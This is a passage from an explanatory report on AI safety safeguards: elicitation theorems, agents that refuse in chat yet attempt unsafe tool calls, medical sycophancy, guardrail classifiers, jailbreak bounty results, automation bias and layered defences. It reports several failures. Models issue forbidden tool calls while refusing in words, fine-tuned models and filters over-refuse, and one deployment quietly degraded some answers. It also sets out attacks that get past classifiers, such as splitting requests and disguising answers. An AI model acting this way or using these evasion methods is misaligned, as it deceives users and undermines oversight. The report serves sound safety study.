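Suppose α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If better training reduces α to one in a trillion, the formula gives 6.3, or seven sentences. Making the bad source a million times rarer therefore adds only three sentences. Generating 16 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln 16 / β, or about half a sentence.

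Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract a bad source from it, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. A few sentences from this copy were enough to make the chat model behave badly too, and an initial instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times as high for the chat model as for its pretrained version. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

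The main objection is that the theorem's result depends mostly on the mixture assumption, and a non-zero probability of bad behaviour is not enough by itself. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence once in a million times, no prompt can make that sentence more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no separate source that always behaves badly.

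Real language models respond to their prompts, so they resemble the mixture more closely than this example does. But they may disregard part of a prompt, or return to good behaviour after a bad passage. Qi and colleagues teach this recovery by training models on answers that turn from harm to refusal. If this training worked reliably, the second assumption would fail.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a harmful prompt exists, not how often a nurse would write one by accident. It is most relevant where an attacker can choose what the model reads, and it covers only the model, not the safeguards around it. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory be one such safeguard.

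### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers mostly train and test refusals in conversation. An agent also makes tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, such as one that fetches a patient's record. Training that changes what a model writes to a user does not necessarily change which commands it issues.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five open models on 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came once as ordinary chat and again in versions with tools available. Fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, such as those that asked for protected health data or left out a required approval. The last two columns of the table cover only requests that the model had refused in chat.

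| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The chat results would have been a poor guide to choosing an agent. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, mainly because it made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

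Tools may not account for the whole gap, because the versions with tools named them explicitly and so were worded differently from the chat version. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, which is too few to explain most of the results but close to the lowest figures in the last column.

Gupta and colleagues also looked in the models for the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. Activation along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activation was associated with unsafe calls. Restoring activation to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. Mostly this was because the model stopped using tools; it seldom made a safer call instead. Strengthening the direction until unsafe calls almost disappeared also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled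 the output.

Leading commercial models also fail at times, as these open ones do. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in areas such as pharmaceuticals and finance. All six sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in their final message. With explicit safety instructions, 219 such cases remained, or about 5% if all of the roughly 4,500 hostile runs planned with those instructions were carried out.

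Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after all tool calls had finished, so a model could have looked up the data, recognised the problem and declined to reveal it. In a hospital that would still be improper access to a record, but it would do less harm than sending the record to an outsider. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found refusals alongside prohibited calls, distinguishes between unsafe advice, an attempted action that is blocked, and an action that takes effect.

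Changing the wording of the system prompt altered the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive of the six models and by 57 for the most sensitive. A supplier's test results may therefore not apply to a hospital that writes its own instructions. The hospital needs to test the agent with its own prompt and tools, and count the actions the agent attempts as well as the requests it refuses.

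Developers can include tool calls in safety training, and neither study shows that the gap would remain if they did. The large differences between models suggest that some training already transfers better to tool calls, but a model's good refusal rate in chat is not evidence that its training has transferred.

### Medical requests that a model should reject

High-stakes failures can happen without a hostile user. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) studied requests based on a simple mistake. For example, a patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol) might ask why one is safer than the other. The correct response is that they are the same drug.

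The researchers used 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. Their earlier work had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly, so wrong answers would not come from a lack of knowledge. They then asked five models to write information that treated the two names as different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B complied 47 times. Llama 3 70B did best, but rejected only 21 of the 50 requests.

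Better instructions helped a great deal. When the prompt allowed the model to refuse and reminded it to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 70B rejected 46, but GPT-4o-mini rejected only 31. The reminder is hard to use because whoever writes the prompt must know in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

Fine-tuning had a more general effect. After training on 300 illogical requests paired with clear rejections, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12, and Llama 3 8B rejected 99, up from 30. Both models also learned to reject similar mistakes about writers, singers and places, and their scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely changed.

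This is good evidence that better training can fix such failures, but even a perfect score on 100 tests rules out only failure rates above 3%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason for just 79 of its rejections, so some may reflect a general habit of refusing. The fine-tuned models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, but a nurse would probably be frustrated if a quarter or more of her valid questions were turned down.

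Chen and colleagues attribute the original failures to training that rewards helpfulness, including RLHF. This is plausible and fits the evidence on sycophancy, but they did not compare models before and after RLHF. The models they tested were already well behind the best available when the study appeared, and newer models that reason before answering may reject these requests without any hint. That would be less reassuring about subtler mistakes, such as a plausible but outdated dose, where there is no obvious contradiction for the model to detect.

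### Comparison with human professionals

Doctors prescribe wrong doses and counsellors miss hints too. If they fail more often than a model would, keeping the model out of a hospital could lead to avoidable deaths. Requiring fewer than one failure in 100,000 answers makes little sense if the people now doing the work fail once in 1,000. This is a strong argument for comparing a model with current practice rather than perfection.

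A fair comparison of models and people has to include the severity of their failures as well as the frequency. The drug-name requests suggest that models and people can fail in quite different ways. A pharmacist who knows that two names refer to the same drug is unlikely to explain why one is safer, although Chen and colleagues did not test pharmacists on these requests.

Two nurses will often make different mistakes, but every hospital that uses the same model may receive the same wrong answer about the same drug. However, a developer who finds the error can correct it everywhere at once, which a hospital cannot do with its staff.

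Newer models will probably fail less often, but rarer failures are harder to measure and may make people less watchful. Suppose nurses choose the wrong dose once in 1,000 times and a pharmacist catches nine in ten of these errors, so patients receive a wrong dose once in 10,000 times. A model that chooses the wrong dose once in 5,000 times makes a fifth as many errors as the nurses. But if the pharmacist comes to trust the model and catches only half of its errors, patients still receive a wrong dose once in 10,000 times.

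## Classifiers that check what goes in and what comes out

A guardrail is a safeguard outside the model's weights, so it can catch some of the model's errors without changing the model. One common kind is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. It can check a request before the model answers, and check the answer before the user has read all of it. Developers can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, so they can fix it faster than they can fix behaviour learned through RLHF.

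### One request through the checks

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant which cleaning products they should never mix. An input classifier estimates a 20% probability that the person is seeking help with a chemical attack. The developers have set the blocking threshold at 80%, so the question goes to the model.

As the model writes its answer, an output classifier updates a second estimate at every token. The estimate stays low while the answer lists chemicals to avoid combining. If the answer turned into instructions for making large amounts of toxic gas, the estimate would pass the threshold and the software would stop the answer partway through.

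By the time a classifier has finished checking an answer, the user may have read the first few sentences, because chat assistants usually show text as they write it. A hospital could hold back each answer until the check has finished, but its staff would wait longer for every reply.

Besides passing or blocking text, the software can escalate a request to a more accurate classifier, a different model or a person. Some commercial tools remove the offending part, or prompt the model again until its answer passes every check (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, *Foundation Models as Guardrails*).

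Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text. A claim that a classifier stops 95% of attacks therefore means little without its false alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and probes

The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as a list of banned phrases. Rules are fast and easy to understand, but they miss paraphrases and ignore context. They work best when the text to be blocked has a fixed format, such as a patient's identity number in an outgoing message.

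A small classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a forbidden request even when the wording is new. Developers can also use a general language model to check text by giving it a written policy along with the text.

A probe uses the main model's activations, which are the numbers the model calculates while processing text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harmful content. Because the main model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

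The table's delays for small classifiers and language-model judges come from tests in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025).

| Check | Added delay | Computing cost | How developers update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Negligible | Negligible | Edit the rules |
| Small trained classifier | 0.04 to 0.08 seconds | Low | Add examples and retrain |
| Language model with a written policy | 0.4 to 9 seconds | High | Edit the policy |
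| Probe | Almost none | Almost none | Retrain, including whenever the main model changes |

A hospital that uses a model over the internet usually can't build a probe, because the developer doesn't give it access to the model's activations. The hospital can add any of the other checks itself.

### From Llama Guard to newer open classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model fine-tuned to classify both prompts and answers. Meta later released Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks images together with text, since a caption can make a harmless picture part of a harmful request.

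Other researchers built classifiers that explain their decisions, which makes mistakes easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues also describe R2-Guard, which uses a separate classifier for each type of harm and then applies logical rules about how the types are related. Training data also grew, and one public dataset, WildGuardMix, has 92,000 labelled examples, including jailbreaks, and covers 13 kinds of risk.

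In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, one version of which checks answers token by token. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the developer supplies with each request. Anyone can download these models, so a hospital's supplier can write its own rules without training a classifier from scratch. The supplier would still have to test how well the classifier applies them.

### How a written list becomes a classifier

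Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a classifier system built to withstand determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of forbidden and allowed content, called a constitution. The chemical weapons version has forbidden categories that include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed ones that include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

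A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in many forms. Developers can respond to a new danger by changing the list of categories and generating new examples.

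Without the allowed categories, the classifiers had trouble distinguishing dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry and caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

Two fine-tuned language models serve as classifiers, one checking requests and the other checking answers. The output classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer early.

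Both classifiers worked better when the team started from a pretrained model than from one already trained to be helpful and harmless. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the earlier safety training used a different definition of harm. For example, a model with that training might treat any discussion of explosives as forbidden, even though the list covers only chemical weapons.

### What the first version stopped, and at what cost

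The team offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people tried to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

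However, the prototype would have been useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

The team also used a sample of the testers' prompts to compare the classifiers with safety training:

| System | Prompts that obtained harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
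| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

In this test, the classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than safety training did. The comparison probably understates the value of the training, because the testers wrote these prompts to get past a safety-trained model. Many testers also changed the forbidden questions so much that even the unguarded model rarely gave a harmful answer.

An improved version that covered only chemical weapons was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%, and those attacks included methods missing from its training data. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could easily be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

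The classifiers wrongly flag specialist questions far more often than they do questions on average. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for experts. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the knowledge to judge difficult chemistry.

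The bounty programme also exposed a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Measuring the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this error, so developers need to test the whole system, including the software that acts on the classifier's decision.

### The successor checks the whole exchange

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such attacks also made the model less capable, lowering its GPQA score from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the checks may therefore receive a worse answer, though how much worse depends on the attack.

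To deal with these attacks, the team replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute to run. The team then reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which used a lightweight first step to reject most of the areas that contained no objects.

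The final version uses a probe for the first step. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two results. The probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone because their mistakes differed more than those of two separate classifiers.

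The table compares the four designs. A serious break is an attack that drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious breaks per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
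| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The classifiers now need much less compute, and the evidence for this is convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add about 1% to the compute used by one of the company's large models.

The evidence that the final version protects better is weaker because serious breaks were rare. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and one in 198,000 on the final version. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and the team changed the questions partway through.

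Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. But the earlier design refused only 0.073% with new thresholds, so most of the drop seems to have come from changes other than the new design.

Universal jailbreaks remained possible with the classifiers in place. Anthropic reports that someone found one in a bounty programme for the first generation. Expert testers outside the later bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade that had no probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. No tester found one for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. This is good evidence that an attack would take skill and time, which may deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

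### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

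share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies the same classifier to three services.

| Harmful requests per million | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

If 100 requests per million are harmful, catching every one would still leave about 2% of flags correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that share to 16%, so developers who want more trustworthy flags should usually reduce false alarms first.

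A cascade checks suspicious exchanges twice. In a one-month trial on real traffic, Anthropic's first check, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of requests, but the full system flagged only 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. However, harmful requests that the first check misses never reach the second. If the first check escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%.

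How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. At the counselling service described earlier, where one conversation in 1,000 contains a veiled hint at suicide, a classifier with the accuracy above would raise about six flags for every real hint it found. Reading each flagged conversation would probably be a good use of a counsellor's time. But if the service ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off each person it found at risk, along with about five others who had given no such hint.

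Attackers can also try again. If a classifier detects 95% of attacks, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Developers can look for repeated flags from the same account. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. But repeated flags don't prove bad intent, because a toxicologist might trigger the same false alarm every day.

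### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Kumar and colleagues argue that any guardrail that reduces residual risk, the harm that still gets through, must block more harmless text, make answers less useful or add delay. They tested this by running commercial services, open classifiers and general language models on sets of attacks and harmless prompts.

Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of harmful prompts a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1, and on harmless prompts a higher score means fewer false alarms. The table shows some of the results.

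| System | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Jailbreaks | Long jailbreaks | Delay on attacks, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.96 |
| ThinkGuard | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.457 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 0.963 | 0.778 | 0.432 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.821 | 0.895 | 0.625 | 1.86 |
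| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

The two Gemini rows show the trade-off most clearly. If the first set contained only harmless prompts and the second only harmful ones, asking Gemini to reason step by step raised detection from about 64% to 81% and false alarms from about 7% to 30%. Microsoft's Azure service made no mistakes on the harmless prompts but scored 0.010 on another set of attacks, which means it caught about one in 200 if every prompt in that set was harmful.

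These results support a trade-off between safety, usefulness and speed within a given system, but not across all systems. Enkrypt AI's product was faster than Gemini with reasoning, raised fewer false alarms and did much better on long attacks, although it caught fewer ordinary jailbreaks. GPT-4o did slightly worse on most sets when asked to reason step by step than when given detailed instructions, and it took more than three times as long. A developer can therefore sometimes improve safety, usefulness and speed together by choosing a better classifier.

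The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose product did well, and one of the attack sets comes from an earlier paper by the same company. Independent tests could rank the products differently. The gap between good results on harmless prompts and poor results on attacks is harder to attribute to bias, because it appears in several rivals' products.

### Whether later systems have eased it

Cunningham and colleagues' system is the best evidence that developers can ease the trade-off. It used much less compute than the earlier design, refused fewer requests and probably offered at least as much protection. But it covered a narrow range of weapons, which most people never ask about.

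False alarms became much more noticeable when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company judged the model capable enough at hacking and biology to need far broader filters, which it admitted were "stricter than would be ideal". The filters flagged something in just under 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, most requests about biology and chemistry triggered the filters, and the question "What is protein?" also did for a time.

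Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing them, and told the user it had done so. This made false alarms less harmful, since a student whose question about protein was wrongly flagged still got an answer. Anthropic also planned to admit some biomedical researchers to a programme without the biology filters. A hospital might similarly give its pharmacists wider access than its visitors, if it can confirm who each user is.

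Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. If someone seemed to want help building an advanced language model, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without saying so. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made these safeguards visible too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. That reasoning would not justify hidden safeguards in medicine, where a nurse needs to know if a safeguard has made an answer worse.

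Anthropic later consulted experts, rewrote its list for biology in more detail and retrained the classifier, which then flagged many fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Requests to the later Claude Opus 5 fell back to a weaker model for cybersecurity reasons less often than requests to Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

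Better classifiers and more precise lists can provide the same level of safety with fewer drawbacks. But as models have become more capable, developers have also applied classifiers to more subjects. In subjects such as biology and hacking, a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words, and no classifier can then tell them apart from the text alone.

### Why a wrong dose is harder to catch

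Classifiers work best on content that people can describe in advance and recognise in the text, such as instructions for making a weapon. A wrong drug dose can't be recognised from the wording alone, because the same dose can be right for one patient and dangerous for another.

The 26% false-alarm rate on expert chemistry questions shows how badly a classifier can do when a judgement requires specialist knowledge, even on a subject it has trained on. A fixed rule could check the dose using the patient's weight and the hospital's drug reference. It would be cheaper and easier to inspect than a classifier, though the software would still have to extract the right drug, number and unit from the answer.

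An output classifier checks only the model's reply, so if the model misses a user's hint at suicide and responds kindly, nothing in the text being checked shows the mistake. An exchange classifier also checks the user's message and could catch the mistake, but only if its training included hints as subtle as the real ones.

Classifiers are also trained models, and they can miss harms that their training did not cover. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers, for example, were not trained to recognise a plan for robbing a bank. A language model wrote their training examples, so they may also miss forms of a danger that those examples left out. Like the toxicity scorers described earlier, a classifier can also mistake a dialect or a sensitive subject for harm, and people who write in that dialect would then have more requests refused.

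A probe can also miss errors because it relies on the main model's activations. If the model calculates a wrong dose exactly as it would a right one, those activations may contain no sign of the error.

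## Limits on actions, human review and how layers combine

A classifier protects people only if it detects the error. Other safeguards restrict what the system can do, regardless of what the model writes, so they can limit the harm from errors that nobody has noticed.

### Limits that don't rely on the model's judgement

In security engineering, "least privilege" means giving a person or program only the access a task requires. In the earlier example, an agent told to delete old test records also deleted real accounts. It could not have done so if its permissions had covered only the test records.

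An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a virtual computer that runs an agent's commands separately from the systems people depend on. Developers decide which outside services the sandbox can reach.

They can also make some actions reversible. If the software hides deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, staff have a month to notice a mistake. Other actions, such as giving a patient an injection, can't be reversed.

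Spending and rate limits cap the damage from a repeated error. An agent limited to changing 20 records an hour can damage at most 160 in an eight-hour shift. But a single change could still be fatal, so rate limits don't replace checks on individual actions.

These limits hold even when the model is badly wrong, as long as the software that enforces them works and the model can't alter it. They also make the system less useful. For example, an agent that can open only one patient's record can't check whether two patients' orders have been swapped.

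### Approved sources and abstention

Developers can have an assistant draw its answers from approved documents, such as a hospital's drug reference. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design in dermatology. Its assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether it has found enough evidence, and searches again if not. It then answers with links to its sources.

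The sources helped the weakest model more than the strongest. On questions from case reports published after the models' training, CORA raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest model tested, from 37.5% to 60.2%. GPT-5, the strongest, improved from 77.1% to 80.5%, so it still got about one question in five wrong.

These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA found enough evidence within three searches. An assistant that abstained from the rest would leave more than half unanswered. That may be acceptable for a drug query if a pharmacist can answer instead, but nurses might stop using an assistant that declines so often.

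Abstention also removes correct answers along with wrong ones. For 192 questions, three doctors each judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. The percentages that Chanda and colleagues report imply the following counts:

| Majority view of the sources | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 |

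Withholding the unsupported answers would have removed 13 of the 24 errors, but also 25 correct answers. The other 11 errors would have reached users with a citation that looked sound. Doctors judged whether the answers were supported, and software making the same judgement might do worse.

### What each layer catches in a medication assistant

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads a patient's record, looks up a drug in the hospital's reference and drafts an order. A fixed rule checks the dose against the permitted range for the patient's weight. A pharmacist must approve the order before anyone gives the drug.

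| Error | Safeguard that should catch it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers an outdated dose | Approved source, which gives the current one |
| It writes milligrams where it should write micrograms | Dose rule |
| A nurse asks about a trial drug that is not in the reference | Abstention |
| The assistant tries to change another patient's order | Permissions, which cover only the open record |
| A fault makes it draft the same order 50 times | Rate limit |
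| It suggests a normal dose of a drug that is wrong for this patient's illness | Pharmacist |
| The record gives a child's weight as 44 kg instead of 20 kg | None |

In the last case, the child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, but someone entered the weight as 44 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the correct dose is 300 milligrams, but the assistant drafts an order for 660. The reference supports the calculation, the dose is within the range for a 44 kg patient, and nothing in the record would lower the model's confidence. The pharmacist sees the same weight on the screen. Every check works as designed, but they all rely on the wrong weight, so the child receives more than twice the correct dose.

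A pharmacist might notice that 44 kg is a lot for a six-year-old. Weighing the child again is more dependable, because it gives the hospital information that didn't come from the record.

### When doctors accept wrong advice

Human review has its own weaknesses. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

Chanda and colleagues studied how 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries used CORA's advice. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

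A reviewer is most valuable as a safeguard when the machine is wrong and the reviewer knows better. This happened 48 times. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of those cases (65%) and gave way in the other 17, even though they had written their answer down beforehand. They resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

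The difference is large, but the numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused all of it. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a wrong answer that seems to have support may be more believable even without the citations.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial in Pakistan that randomised the quality of the AI advice physicians received. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

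Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, so neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them. But both groups had access to advice, so the gap in scores reflects both the harm from bad advice and any benefit from good advice.

Experience makes human reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but not by enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept.

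Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without help from an image model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 diagnostic errors were attributed to pathologists adopting its mistakes, or one for every ten wrong predictions.

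*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

The risk therefore seems to depend on the task and on how persuasive the wrong answer is. A hospital can't assume that its pharmacists will catch nine errors in ten just because pharmacists elsewhere do. It could measure how many they catch by adding orders with known errors to a training version of the system.

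### Making review more reliable

Adding a reviewer does not always improve average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. CORA's results suggest the same. The assistant was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions in the table above, while doctors using it scored 82.6% across the whole study. The two scores cover somewhat different questions, but the doctors might have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave.

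Even so, a pharmacist who rejects several good orders but stops one fatal dose may lower the average and still make patients safer. The hospital needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

Giving reviewers more information can help or mislead them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three families of language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

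*AI Consilium* describes one experiment in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations, and another in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. A green traffic light beside a wrong answer could have the same effect as a misleading citation.

### How much several layers add

If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous errors and their misses are independent, all three miss the same error in

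0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of cases

The result changes if some errors defeat every layer for the same reason, as the child's wrong weight did. Suppose such a common cause is present in 5% of cases, and each layer still misses 10% overall. Each layer must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases, because 5% + 95% × 5.3% is about 10%. If those other misses are independent, all three layers miss

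0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5% of cases

This is fifty times the first result, although each layer tested by itself would look exactly the same. In general, if each of n layers misses a share m of dangerous errors and a common cause defeats them all in a share c,

share missed by all = c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

The table shows the result when each layer misses 10%.

| Cases with a common cause | Missed by two layers | By three | By six |
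|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.82% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.26% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If a common cause makes every layer fail in 5% of cases, doubling the number of layers from three to six barely reduces the share of errors missed. Adding a weaker check that does not share the cause helps much more. If the hospital added a second weighing that missed 30% of dangerous errors, whatever their cause, the share missed by all four layers would fall from 5% to 1.5%.

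If a model makes one dangerous error in every 5,000 orders, three layers would let through one error per five million orders if they were independent, and one per 100,000 with the common cause.

Developers therefore need to test the layers together on the same cases and count the errors that pass all of them. By the rule given earlier, if none of 300 planted errors gets through, the joint miss rate is probably below 1%. But this estimate covers only the kinds of error the testers thought to plant. An attacker will also look for weaknesses that the layers share, so the miss rate for attacks can be far higher than an estimate based on accidental errors.

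### Whether safety techniques fail together

Casper and colleagues argue that RLHF is not a complete framework for safe AI and that developers should combine several redundant strategies. Engineers call this defence in depth and use it in nuclear plants. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs", which is a reason to apply the approach to AI.

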